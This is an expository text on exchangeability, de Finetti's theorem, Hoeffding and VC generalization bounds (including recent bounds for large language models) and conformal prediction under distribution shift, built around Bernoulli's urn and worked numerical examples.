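A small model shows how such a person would reason. An observer has made six draws with replacement from an urn and thinks there is an even chance that the urn stayed the same throughout. Otherwise, someone swapped it once for another urn, and the swap is equally likely to have come after any of the first five draws. The shares of white balls in the two urns are independent and uniformly distributed. The six draws were black, black, black, white, white, white.

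For each possible time of the exchange, the observer uses the formula k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! to find the probability of the draws before it and the probability of the draws after it, then multiplies the two. An exchange after the third draw, for example, gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The observer then weights these figures by the starting probabilities, 1/2 for no exchange and 1/10 for each possible time, to get the third column of the table. For the last column, the observer applies the rule of succession only to the draws from the current urn.

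| Urn exchanged | Probability of the six draws | Probability of this case after the draws | Chance that the next draw is white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1/140 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| After draw 1 | 1/120 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| After draw 2 | 1/60 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| After draw 3 | 1/16 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| After draw 4 | 1/60 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| After draw 5 | 1/120 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

Averaged over the six cases, the chance that the next draw is white is 0.69. If the three whites had come first and the three blacks last, it would be 0.31. The rule of succession gives 1/2 for either order, because it uses only the number of whites. Under the model, three blacks followed by three whites are also about twice as probable as an alternation of the same six pebbles, whereas exchangeability would require the two orders to be equally probable.

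Recent draws count for more because they are more likely to come from the urn now in use. Suppose that someone exchanges the urn with probability 1/100 before every draw. However long the record, the current urn has been in use for only about 100 draws on average, and draws made before the last exchange contain no information about it. An estimate from 100 draws is typically off by about 0.05. A longer record would not help even if the observer knew the date of every exchange, so there is a limit to the certainty that observations can give, the "asymptote" that Bernoulli had looked for and not found.

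The model does not refute Leibniz either. It assumes how often urns are exchanged and what kinds may arrive, and it treats successive urns as draws from one fixed distribution. Leibniz could raise the same objection to that distribution, since a new disease may be unlike all earlier new diseases. A further level could allow the rate and kind of change to change too, but the observer can learn about the highest level of any such model only if that level stays fixed.

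### Partial exchangeability

De Finetti knew that full exchangeability is often too much to ask, and proposed a weaker condition in *On the condition of partial exchangeability* (1971). The observer sorts the observations into kinds and judges the order irrelevant within each kind, without treating the kinds as interchangeable. With two kinds, and an unlimited supply of each, the representation becomes

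P = ∫∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ qʲ(1 − q)ᵐ⁻ʲ dμ(p, q),

where k of the n observations of one kind are white, and j of the m observations of the other.

The distribution μ now also determines how much the observer can learn about one kind from the other. If it allows only cases with p = q, the two kinds are fully exchangeable and the observer can pool them. If it makes p and q independent, observations of one kind don't help predict the other.

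Most realistic opinions lie between treating the old and new death rates as equal and treating them as unrelated. Suppose that Bernoulli's 300 men, 200 of whom died within ten years, lived in a town before it drained its marshes. An observer thinks there is an even chance that the drainage made no difference to the death rate. If it did make a difference, the observer treats the new rate as independent of the old one. Each rate has a uniform prior distribution. For the first man after the drainage, the chance of death within ten years is then 0.58, halfway between 201/302 and 1/2. If only two of the first ten men die, the chance for the next man falls to about 0.27, whereas pooling all 310 men would give 0.65.

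Partial exchangeability thus lets an observer use old records without trusting them completely, and it lets a few new observations outweigh many old ones. But the observer has to know which class each case belongs to. The draining of a marsh can be dated, while a new disease may kill for years before anyone recognises it, and until then the observer will count the deaths it causes in the old class.

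The condition can also allow for dependence between neighbouring observations, as in the series of reports where a coin toss decides whether to repeat the last colour. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman studied a form of partial exchangeability that permits this. It requires two sequences to be equally probable only if they start with the same colour and contain the same number of each kind of step, such as white to black. Gavalakis and colleagues note that Diaconis and Freedman represented such sequences in terms of Markov chains, in which the probabilities for each observation depend only on the one before. The observer again learns about something fixed, here the probabilities of the steps.

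### Infinite and finite sequences

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d., but for infinite sequences the two have the same testable content, so exchangeability leaves no more room for a changing world. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2026) explains why. A statistical test rejects a hypothesis if the data fall into a set A that is improbable under that hypothesis. If every i.i.d. distribution gives A a probability of at most 1 percent, then so does every average of i.i.d. distributions. By de Finetti's theorem, every exchangeable distribution is such an average. Any test that rejects one assumption therefore rejects the other at the same level.

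The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov objected to arguments of this kind because nobody observes an infinite sequence. For sequences of a fixed length, exchangeability and the i.i.d. assumption can differ greatly. For example, de Finetti's representation fails for two draws without replacement from a small urn, where drawing one white pebble makes a second less likely.

Vovk gives a more dramatic example. Someone shuffles N cards numbered from 1 to N and turns them over one by one. The results are exchangeable, and all N values are certain to be different. If the observations were i.i.d., the probability of seeing each of the N numbers exactly once would be at most

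N!/Nᴺ.

This is about 0.6 percent for N = 7, and by N = 18 it is below the roughly one in 3 million that particle physicists require to announce a discovery. Vovk proves that no event can have a larger ratio between its probabilities under the two assumptions.

The difference is smaller but still noticeable when there are only two possible values. If 1,000 coin tosses are i.i.d., the probability of exactly 500 heads is at most 2.5 percent, whatever the coin's bias. If the tosses are merely exchangeable, that result can be certain. But two-valued data are unusual in machine learning, where cases usually have features complex enough that few are exactly alike.

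De Finetti's theorem survives in an approximate form if the observations are part of a much longer exchangeable sequence. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and Freedman consider the first k of n exchangeable observations and measure the total variation distance between their joint distribution and the nearest average of i.i.d. distributions. If each observation has c possible values, the distance is at most

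ck/n,

and for any number of possible values it is at most

k(k − 1)/(2n).

Their own figures are twice as large because they define the distance as twice the largest difference in probability. The proof compares draws with and without replacement, as in the sketch above.

Neither rate can be improved in general. If someone draws 23 cards without replacement from a pack of 365 different cards, no card appears twice. With replacement, the probability of a repeat is about 0.507, as in the birthday problem. The distance between the two procedures is therefore about 0.507, and no other average of i.i.d. distributions is closer to the draws without replacement. For two colours, *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) describes the distance between drawing with and without replacement as growing roughly in proportion to the fraction of the urn drawn.

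The bounds determine how large a group the observer must judge exchangeable. Titius and the 300 men make k = 301, and each either dies within ten years or does not. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.01, the observer would have to consider them part of an exchangeable group of 60,200 men. If each observation were a detailed medical history, with no limit on the number of possible values, the group would need about 4.5 million. An observer who expects conditions to stay the same for the next few hundred men, but not for the next few million, cannot rely on these bounds.

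The rule of succession needs much less. Suppose the observer considers only the 301 men exchangeable and thinks every total number of deaths among them, from 0 to 301, equally likely. After 200 deaths among the first 300, the total must be 201 if Titius dies and 200 if he doesn't. There are 301!/(201! 100!) ways to arrange 201 deaths, so each has a probability proportional to 201! 100!. There are 301!/(200! 101!) ways to arrange 200 deaths, so each has a probability proportional to 200! 101!. The odds that Titius dies are therefore 201 to 101, so the probability is again 201/302. Conformal prediction, which builds prediction sets from ranks, also needs only that the past cases and the next one be exchangeable.

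Vovk points out that putting observations already collected in random order makes them exchangeable, although they may still be far from i.i.d. An insurer can do this with the records of the 300 men, both dead and surviving. But Titius is still alive, so the insurer cannot include his death in the shuffle.

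## Where a learning guarantee uses the i.i.d. assumption

Bernoulli's theorem bounds how far the observed share of white pebbles is likely to be from the true share. Learning theory gives similar bounds on the gap between a predictor's observed error and its risk. These bounds hold even when someone chose the predictor because it did well on the data, a complication absent from Bernoulli's urn problem. The proofs use different parts of the i.i.d. assumption at different steps.

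### One predictor, fixed in advance

Suppose that developers have finished an email filter h and test it on n labelled messages that they did not use to build it. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be its losses on these messages, all between 0 and 1. Their average is the observed error R̂(h), and the risk is R(h). The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the standard inequality for this case in 1963:

P( |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

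The proof in Seldin's textbook treats errors in the two directions separately. For an observed error that is too high by ε or more, it runs as follows:

1. The messages all have the distribution that defines the risk, so every loss has the expected value R(h). Let D be the sum of the differences Zᵢ − R(h). The observed error is too high by at least ε exactly when D ≥ nε.
2. For any positive number λ, this is the same event as exp(λD) ≥ exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c. The probability is therefore at most E[exp(λD)] / exp(λnε).
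3. The quantity exp(λD) is a product of n factors, one for each message. If the messages are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values.
4. Each factor has an expected value of at most exp(λ²/8), whatever the distribution of the losses between 0 and 1.
5. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This is smallest for λ = 4ε, which gives exp(−2nε²).

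Identical distribution enters in step 1 and independence in step 3.

Bernoulli wanted odds of 1,000 to 1 that the observed share of white would lie within 1/50 of the true share. Setting Hoeffding's bound, 2 exp(−2n/2,500), equal to 1/1,001 gives n = 9,503, compared with Bernoulli's 25,550. The exact minimum for a 3:2 urn is lower still, but Hoeffding's formula does not contain the ratio. An observer can therefore use it without knowing the ratio, which the draws are supposed to reveal, and this removes the small circularity in Bernoulli's calculation.

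For the filter that misfiled 30 of 1,000 messages, the one-sided version of the inequality puts the risk below 7.8 percent with 99 percent confidence. A sharper inequality in Seldin's book, which accounts for how rare the errors were, lowers this bound to 4.9 percent.

The 99 percent is a probability over samples. Seldin notes that the observed error is random and the risk is fixed, so the inequality does not justify the inference from sample to ratio that Bernoulli lacked. Developers who apply it to many filters can expect to be wrong about at most 1 percent of them, but they may be wrong far more often about the filters with the best scores.

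### Choosing among many predictors

Developers usually compare many filters on the same messages and keep the best. If 1,000 filters each label ten test messages by tossing a coin, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one labels all ten correctly. Such a filter has an observed error of 0 but a risk of 1/2.

Selection does this by breaking exchangeability. Replacing one test message with a new one might have made a different filter win. Seldin explains that old and new messages are therefore not interchangeable for the winning filter, even if the messages are i.i.d.

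The usual remedy is to require that the observed error be accurate for every candidate at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. For M predictors, it gives

P( |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε for some h ) ≤ 2M exp(−2nε²).

To keep this probability below δ, the developers need

n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

With 1,000 rules, an error tolerance of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.01, this comes to 2,442 cases. A single rule would need 1,060 cases and a million rules would need 3,823, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of M. The union bound itself does not use the i.i.d. assumption, since it holds for any events, whether or not they are independent.

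A class of rules can still be too large. In one of Seldin's examples, a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or odd day of the month. With 200 students there are 2²⁰⁰ possible rules. After seeing 100 students, the learner can always find a rule that fits them perfectly, but it can only guess about the others, so its risk averages at least 1/4. The formula gives a margin of 85 percentage points here, which is correct but too wide to be useful.

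M must count every rule that anyone has compared on the data. When research groups test their methods on one public dataset and publish the best results, the relevant class contains every rule that any group tried. Seldin considers many popular datasets heavily overfitted for this reason, meaning that the published errors are lower than the true risks.

### Infinitely many rules

Most classes of rules in practical use are infinite. For example, a filter could mark a message as spam if links make up more than a share c of its text, and every number c between 0 and 1 gives a different rule. But if a sample contains n messages with different shares of links, the labels change only when c passes one of those shares, so these rules can label the sample in only n + 1 ways.

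Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis turned this observation into a general theory. The VC dimension of a class, named after them, is the largest number d for which rules in the class can produce all 2ᵈ labellings of some set of d cases. The link filters have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single message either label but cannot mark the one of two messages with fewer links as spam and the other as genuine. Rules that separate points in a plane by a straight line have VC dimension 3.

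When the number of cases, n, exceeds d, the number of labellings grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. It is at most nᵈ + 1, and often well below that. For example, straight lines can produce at most 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points.

The proof that a finite VC dimension is enough compares the sample with a second one that nobody collects:

1. Imagine another n cases from the same distribution, independent of the first n. If some rule's observed error on the first sample is too low by ε, its error on the second is probably close to its risk. The two observed errors then differ by at least ε/2. The first event is at most twice as probable as a difference of that size for some rule.
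2. Put all 2n cases together, shuffle them, and deal half to each sample. Because the cases are exchangeable, this changes no probabilities.
3. Hold the 2n cases fixed, so that only the deal is random. The rules can label them in at most (2n)ᵈ + 1 ways. For each labelling, the errors are now fixed, and a large difference arises only if the deal puts too many of them in the second half. Hoeffding's inequality for draws without replacement limits this probability to exp(−nε²/8).
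4. Apply the union bound to the labellings, of which there are finitely many.

If a rule makes five errors on 20 messages, for instance, the chance that a random deal puts all five in the second ten is 1.6 percent. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( 8 ln( 2((2n)ᵈ + 1)/δ ) / n ).

For straight lines, with the same tolerance of 0.05 and failure probability of 0.01, this takes about 137,000 cases.

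Shuffling requires only exchangeability. Independence is needed for the first step, which connects the imagined second sample to the risk. Developers who just wanted to compare the errors on n past messages with those on the next n could skip that step and assume only that the 2n messages are exchangeable. But the assumption would then have to hold for the real future messages. It fails if fraudsters change their wording after message n, because every message with the new wording then falls in the second half, whereas a shuffle would spread such messages over both.

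A finite VC dimension is also necessary for a guarantee that holds under every distribution. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents finite VC dimension as what separates classes that are learnable in this sense from those that are not. If the dimension is infinite, then for every n the rules can label some set of 2n cases in all possible ways, and random labels on those cases recreate the problem of the students' birthdays.

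### What dependence and change destroy

Dependence undermines step 3 of Hoeffding's proof. Suppose a test set of 10,000 messages consists of 1,000 different messages in ten copies each, because spammers send the same text to many people. With n = 10,000, the inequality appears to guarantee the error rate to within 1.6 percentage points at 99 percent confidence. But there are only 1,000 independent cases, so the guarantee is only to within 5.1 points. The observed error still converges to the risk, but the developers need ten times as many messages for the same precision.

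In the extreme case, every report in an endless series gives the colour of the same pebble, and the average never converges to the overall mean. Those reports are exchangeable, so exchangeability does not guarantee convergence to that mean. Whether this matters depends on what the next cases are. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable series behaves like i.i.d. draws from a distribution Q that was picked at random. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each Q, so the observed error still converges to the risk under the Q that was picked. If the pebble is white and all later reports are of the same pebble, an observed frequency of 1 is the right forecast.

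Hoeffding proved that his bound also holds for draws without replacement from a fixed collection, even though those draws are dependent. If the first draws contain too many white pebbles, the remaining pebbles include too few, so later draws tend to bring the average back towards the true share.

If the distribution changes, the proof is still valid, but its conclusion no longer applies to new data. Suppose that after the filter with a 3 percent observed error goes into use, fraudsters learn to imitate delivery notices, and it misfiles 20 percent of messages. The bound of 7.8 percent still holds for the risk under the old distribution, but users no longer receive messages from that distribution. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter.

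Changes during data collection are harder to notice. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to independent observations with different expected values, and it limits how far the observed average is likely to be from the average of those values. If a filter's true error rate was 2 percent for the first half of the test messages and 10 percent for the second, the observed error will settle near 6 percent, with limits as narrow as if the rate had stayed the same. Independence makes the observed error a reliable estimate of the average error rate during the test, but using it to predict the error rate on future messages also requires identical distribution.

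### The argument from curves

Bernoulli conceded to Leibniz that a curve drawn through a few points is an unreliable guide to the true curve unless that curve is simple. He did not define simplicity, but a finite VC dimension is one exact definition.

The philosopher Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, describes VC dimension as a measure of a family's "wiggle room". Some cubic passes through any four points at different positions, whereas a straight line usually misses most of them. The definition can be applied to curves by giving points above the curve one label and points below it the other. Polynomials up to a fixed degree then have a finite VC dimension, while polynomials of all degrees together have an infinite one. Bernoulli's reply about the fifth point on a parabola failed because he had set no limit on the degree. In a class of finite dimension,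 the disagreement among the surviving curves eventually shrinks.

A class of curves can have infinite VC dimension even with only two adjustable numbers. Strevens notes that this is true of the curves y = a sin(bx), because a large enough b lets the curve oscillate through almost any set of points.

The VC bound also assumes less than Bernoulli did, since his premise was about nature itself. The bound restricts the rules that the learner considers, and it holds whether or not the true law is among them. If the law is too complicated for the class, even the best rule in the class will make many errors on the sample, and the learner will see them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed starting from a sequence of ever larger classes and choosing the rule that best balances low observed error with its class's VC dimension.

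The guarantee is a good answer to the argument from curves, provided that the new points come from the same distribution as the old ones. In the example with observations at x = 0, 1 and 2, the prediction was for x = 3, which is outside the observed range. If x is time, future points never come from the same distribution as past ones, so the bound does not apply to them.

Restricting the class further does not help. The smallest class that leaves anything to learn contains two laws. If the ratio is constant under one and changes after 25,550 draws under the other, the first 25,550 draws fit both equally well, so no limit on complexity answers Leibniz's point about new diseases.

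### How loose the bounds are

For large neural networks, the VC bound is usually far too weak to use. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines a bound as vacuous if it exceeds the largest possible loss. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a nearly exact result that the VC dimension of networks with P weights in L layers is roughly proportional to P × L × log P. For a million weights in ten layers, this is on the order of 100 million. The margin in the formula above would then stay above 100 percentage points until there were about 20 billion labelled cases.

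Better constants would not solve the problem. *Conjugate Learning Theory* points out that large networks can fit random labels perfectly and still do well on real data. With two equally likely random labels, a network that fits the sample has an observed error of 0 and a risk of 1/2. A VC bound depends only on the class and the number of cases, so it must allow for a gap of 1/2 even when the labels are real.

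Developers can avoid the difficulty by testing the finished network on fresh data. With 10,000 independent test messages, they can be 99 percent confident that its risk is at most 1.5 percentage points above its observed error, however many weights it has. Bounds computed from the training data are still useful because they can help explain why a network generalises and do not require setting labelled cases aside.

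Many recent bounds replace the size of the class with a cost for each rule. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives every rule a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and ln(1/weight) takes the place of ln M. If a rule takes C bits to describe in a code fixed beforehand, its weight can be 2⁻ᶜ, and the margin becomes

√( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With 450,000 cases, a rule that takes 6,000 bits to describe has a margin of about 7 percentage points. A rule described by four billion 16-bit weights would have a margin 222 times the largest possible loss.

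Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this approach for a language model with four billion parameters. They treated the original model as fixed, so only the changes made in further training needed a short description. They first trained a version with many adjustable numbers, then trained a much more constrained version to imitate it and rounded its numbers to five levels. The bound depends on the final rule and not on the search that found it, so the first version's complexity does not loosen it.

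On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed model's measured accuracy, but above the original model's. Compression lowered accuracy, and the final model kept 84 to 97 percent of the first version's. The argument also requires the original model to be independent of the training problems, but several of the datasets were public, so that model may already have been trained on some of them.

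Other results are less tight. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features that a model uses, rather than counting its weights. For the language model GPT-2 Small, it guarantees a loss of at most 14.84 bits, against 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. With 32,000 calibration cases instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because random guessing does better.

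The same problem arises when developers choose only a prompt, the text that instructs a model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, so with 100 labelled cases the finite-class margin exceeds 100 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) obtains useful bounds by giving some prompts more weight than others in advance.

Generalization bounds can tighten as models grow. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied language models whose training data grow in proportion to their parameters. They found that larger models have less variable losses and that rounding their weights introduces less error, so the upper bound on the gap between training loss and risk shrinks. Their proof uses a martingale inequality, which compares each loss with its expected value given the earlier observations,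 so it does not require the observations to be independent.

Tightening a bound does not extend it to new conditions. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds hold only if the deployment distribution matches the training distribution. The error rate on a new distribution can be bounded using labelled cases from that distribution that played no part in choosing the model. This bound has no term for the model's description length, only a Hoeffding term for one fixed predictor. About 1,060 such cases are enough to measure the new error rate to within five percentage points at 99 percent confidence.

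## Prediction sets and tests based on ranks

The proof of the VC bound shuffles past and imagined cases together, and that step needs only exchangeability. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and several collaborators developed in the early 2000s, relies on that step alone. It outputs a set of labels meant to include the true one, called a prediction set, rather than a single guess. It guarantees the set's coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds for any predictor, however bad, and for any number of past cases.

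### Nineteen errors and a new one

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a new patient will stay. Split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe as the version people use more often in practice, has four steps:

1. Fit a predictor f to some of the past patients.
2. Take n other past patients and compute a score for each. Here the score is the size of the error, Sᵢ = |Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)|.
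3. Choose an error level α, such as 0.1 for 90 percent coverage. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and let q be the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient with features X, output every label whose score would be at most q. These are the stays from f(X) − q to f(X) + q.

With 19 held-out patients and 90 percent coverage, the cutoff is the 18th smallest error, because 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the two largest errors are 3.9 and 6.5 days, the cutoff is 3.9 days. A patient with a predicted stay of 7 days then gets an interval from 3.1 to 10.9 days.

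The hospital fixed f before it looked at the 19 patients, so the same rule produces all 20 scores, including the new patient's. If the 20 patients are exchangeable, their scores are too. Without ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th, counting from smallest to largest. The interval misses the true stay only if the new score exceeds the 18th smallest of the other 19, which means it ranks 19th or 20th. That has probability 2/20, so the coverage is exactly 90 percent.

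For other values of n and α the rounding adds a little, and without ties

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Ties can only raise the coverage. With fewer than nine held-out cases for 90 percent coverage, or fewer than 99 for 99 percent, the position in step 3 does not exist and the set has to include every possible label.

The argument assumes only that the 20 patients are exchangeable. They need not belong to a much longer exchangeable series, as the finite versions of de Finetti's theorem require. The patients in step 1 can also differ from the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the held-out cases and the new one need only be exchangeable given the data used for fitting. The guarantee still holds for a predictor fitted in another country, although the intervals would be wider if its errors were larger.

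Holding cases back leaves fewer for fitting the predictor. Full conformal prediction avoids this by adding the new case to the data with each possible label in turn and refitting the predictor every time, which is usually far too slow. Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, study a predictor that keeps learning as cases arrive. The current predictor scores each case before the case joins the training data. Because the scores come from different predictors, the simple ranking argument fails. For exchangeable cases, Cheng and colleagues still prove coverage of at least 1 − 2α when the target is 1 − α, or 80 percent for a target of 90 percent. The guarantee is closer to 1 − α if the predictor is stable.

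### What the 90 percent refers to

The coverage guarantee is an average over patients. If 80 percent of patients have routine operations and the interval always covers their stays, it could cover only half of the other patients' stays and still reach 90 percent overall. A doctor who knows that a patient has complications cannot rely on 90 percent coverage for that patient.

*Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) notes that no method can guarantee 90 percent coverage for every possible set of features without further assumptions. The paper also measures how uneven coverage can be in practice, using a method that widens or narrows its intervals after each outcome. On hourly electricity data, the method's coverage in a given hour of the day differed from 90 percent by 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with about 1.3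 expected from chance alone. Giving more weight to past errors from similar hours reduced the average difference to 3.2 points.

If the relevant groups are known in advance, the hospital can compute a separate q for each one. This approach, called Mondrian conformal prediction, requires exchangeability only within each group, much like de Finetti's partial exchangeability. But each group needs enough held-out cases of its own.

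The guarantee is also an average over samples of held-out patients. The hospital has one sample, and its 19 errors may happen to be small. If the patients are i.i.d., about 8 percent of samples of 19 give an interval that covers fewer than 80 percent of future patients. With 999 held-out patients, about 95 percent of samples give an interval that covers between 88 and 92 percent of future patients.

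### Coverage without exchangeability

Suppose the hospital changes its discharge policy, so that old and new patients are no longer exchangeable. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on how much coverage this can cost. Their method gives each held-out case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and gives the new case a weight of 1. Each held-out case then has the share

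w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

The cut-off q is now the smallest score such that the held-out cases with scores up to q have a combined share of at least 1 − α. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary method.

Let Z be the whole sequence of held-out cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. With d for total variation distance, the theorem is

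P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ).

If the cases are exchangeable, a swap does not change the joint distribution, so every distance is 0 and the coverage is at least 1 − α whatever the weights. The proof has four steps:

1. Call a position in the sequence extreme if its score lies above the weighted 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 scores. The extreme positions never have a combined share of more than α.
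2. Suppose the set misses the new label. The held-out cases with lower scores than the new case then have a combined share of at least 1 − α. Now swap the new case with case i. Case i moves to the last position, which has the largest share, so the combined share of the lower scores does not fall. Position i, where the new case now stands, is therefore extreme in the swapped sequence.
3. The probability that position i is extreme in the swapped sequence is at most d(Z, Zⁱ) higher than in the original one.
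4. Average over all positions in proportion to their shares. By step 1, the average for the original sequence is at most α. The probability of a miss is therefore at most α plus the weighted sum of the distances.

For independent cases, the distance d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. This bound can be small even when a long series is clearly not exchangeable. In an example from Barber and colleagues, each label is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 alternates between just above and just below one half. If it alternates between 0.51 and 0.49, the loss of coverage is at most 4 percentage points, although a long enough record would almost certainly reveal the alternation.

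The theorem also holds if we use the distances between the sequences of scores instead of those between the full data, and the distances between scores are often much smaller. If the hospital starts to admit older patients, the loss is zero as long as the patients are independent and the hospital's errors keep the same distribution.

### An abrupt change, and slow drift

To limit the effect of old cases, the hospital can let the weights decay by a factor ρ for each step into the past, so that the most recent case has weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on. Suppose the distribution changed abruptly 50 steps ago, and that the cases are independent. The last 50 held-out cases have the same distribution as the new one, so their distances are 0. The earlier cases may be completely different, with distances of up to 1. For a long record, their combined share is

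(ρ⁵¹ + ρ⁵² + …) / (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = ρ⁵¹.

With ρ = 0.95 this is 0.073, so a 90 percent interval still has at least 82.7 percent coverage. Barber and colleagues give the slightly looser bound ρ⁵⁰, or 0.077. The table gives the largest possible loss, in percentage points, for a record of 1,000 held-out cases.

| Steps since the change | Equal weights | Decay of 0.99 a step | Decay of 0.95 a step |
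|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99 | 95 |
| 10 | 98.9 | 90 | 57 |
| 50 | 94.9 | 60 | 7 |
| 100 | 89.9 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 79.9 | 13 | below 0.1 |

Immediately after the change, none of the three guarantees any coverage, since a loss of 90 points leaves none. Faster decay shortens this period but leaves less data to work with. Weights that are multiplied by 0.95 at each step are worth about 39 equally weighted cases, however long the record is. They also give the new case at least 0.05 of the total weight. The held-out cases then have at most 0.95, which is too little for 99 percent coverage, so the interval at that level is always infinite.

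Slow drift is easier to deal with. If the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation distance per step, coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.95, a drift of 0.001 per step lowers coverage by at most 4 percentage points.

These are worst cases, and the losses that Barber and colleagues measured were smaller. On electricity data collected from two Australian states between 1996 and 1999, ordinary conformal prediction with a 90 percent target covered 85.2 percent of outcomes. When they shuffled the data, it covered 89.9 percent, so the shortfall came from the order of the cases. Weights that decayed by a factor of 0.99 per step raised coverage on the unshuffled data to 89.0 percent, with intervals about 7 percent wider.

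The loss of coverage was larger for predictions of how the Democratic vote changed between the 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections. Intervals based on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone contained the actual change in only 74.3 percent of the 1,957 counties elsewhere. Time-decaying weights cannot help with this kind of difference. Reweighting can restore the coverage guarantee if only the frequencies of the features have changed and the ratio of new to old frequencies is known.

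### The distances are unknown

Nobody can compute the guaranteed coverage from the data, because it depends on distances that involve the distribution of the new case. The hospital has no labelled case from that distribution if the change has only just happened. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem from coverage to other losses, such as the share of correct labels that a set leaves out, and also says that the distances are typically unknown. Barber and colleagues advise choosing weights from prior knowledge, such as a belief that drift is gradual. They add that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case comes from a distribution unlike any in the past.

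Opoku and Banahene instead assumed that prediction errors have similar distributions when the stretches of the series just before them have similar patterns. A constant L limits how fast the distributions can differ as the patterns do. Past data can show that a proposed L is too small, because two groups of past cases may differ by more than it allows. But data cannot show that L is large enough, because the cases that would reveal a larger difference may not have occurred yet. In a simulation where the true constant was about 0.61, the data ruled out no value of L above 0.08.

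The theorem therefore makes Bernoulli's premise of "like circumstances" quantitative without removing it. A hospital that assumes a drift of at most 0.001 per step can calculate the consequences, and a reader who doubts that figure can substitute another. Leibniz's objection would still apply to the choice of figure.

### Betting against exchangeability

Past data cannot certify that the next case will be exchangeable with the others, but they can provide evidence that exchangeability has already failed. The same ranks can serve as a test. As each case arrives, the hospital ranks its score among all the scores so far and computes

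pₙ = (number of earlier scores larger than Sₙ + θₙ) / n,

where θₙ is a random number between 0 and 1 that smooths out the steps between ranks. A small pₙ means an unusually large error. If the cases are exchangeable, each pₙ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The values are also independent of one another. For example, p₂₀ depends on which of the first 20 scores came last. Later values depend on those 20 scores but not on their order, and under exchangeability, knowing the scores without their order gives no information about which came last.

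This makes it possible to bet. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a betting function f that is never negative and has an average of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. After each case, the tester multiplies the capital by f(pₙ), which gives

Mₙ = f(p₁) × f(p₂) × … × f(pₙ).

Under exchangeability the expected capital after the next case equals the present capital. A process with this property is a martingale, and one built from these ranks is a conformal test martingale. For a capital that starts at 1 and is never negative, Ville's inequality gives

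P(Mₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c.

A tester who stops when their capital reaches c still has an expected capital of at most 1, so the probability of reaching c is at most 1/c. An alarm set to go off at a capital of 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitoring lasts. Running a separate, independent test at the 1 percent level every day would instead give a 97 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

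The tester has to bet on ranks, not on the observations. Suppose a bet on the next pebble multiplies the capital by a if it is white and by b if it is black. To be fair under every i.i.d. distribution, the bet must satisfy ap + b(1 − p) = 1 for every share p of white pebbles, which forces a = b = 1. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, notes that a tester who uses all the information in the observations can therefore never win or lose anything. A fair bet on ranks can still win or lose because the distribution of the ranks is the same for every p.

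Vovk applied such a test to a standard collection of 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. The capital reached 4.71 × 10¹⁸ on the digits in their original order and, with the same bets, ended at 0.0142 on a shuffled copy. Machine-learning researchers had used these digits with methods whose guarantees assume i.i.d. data.

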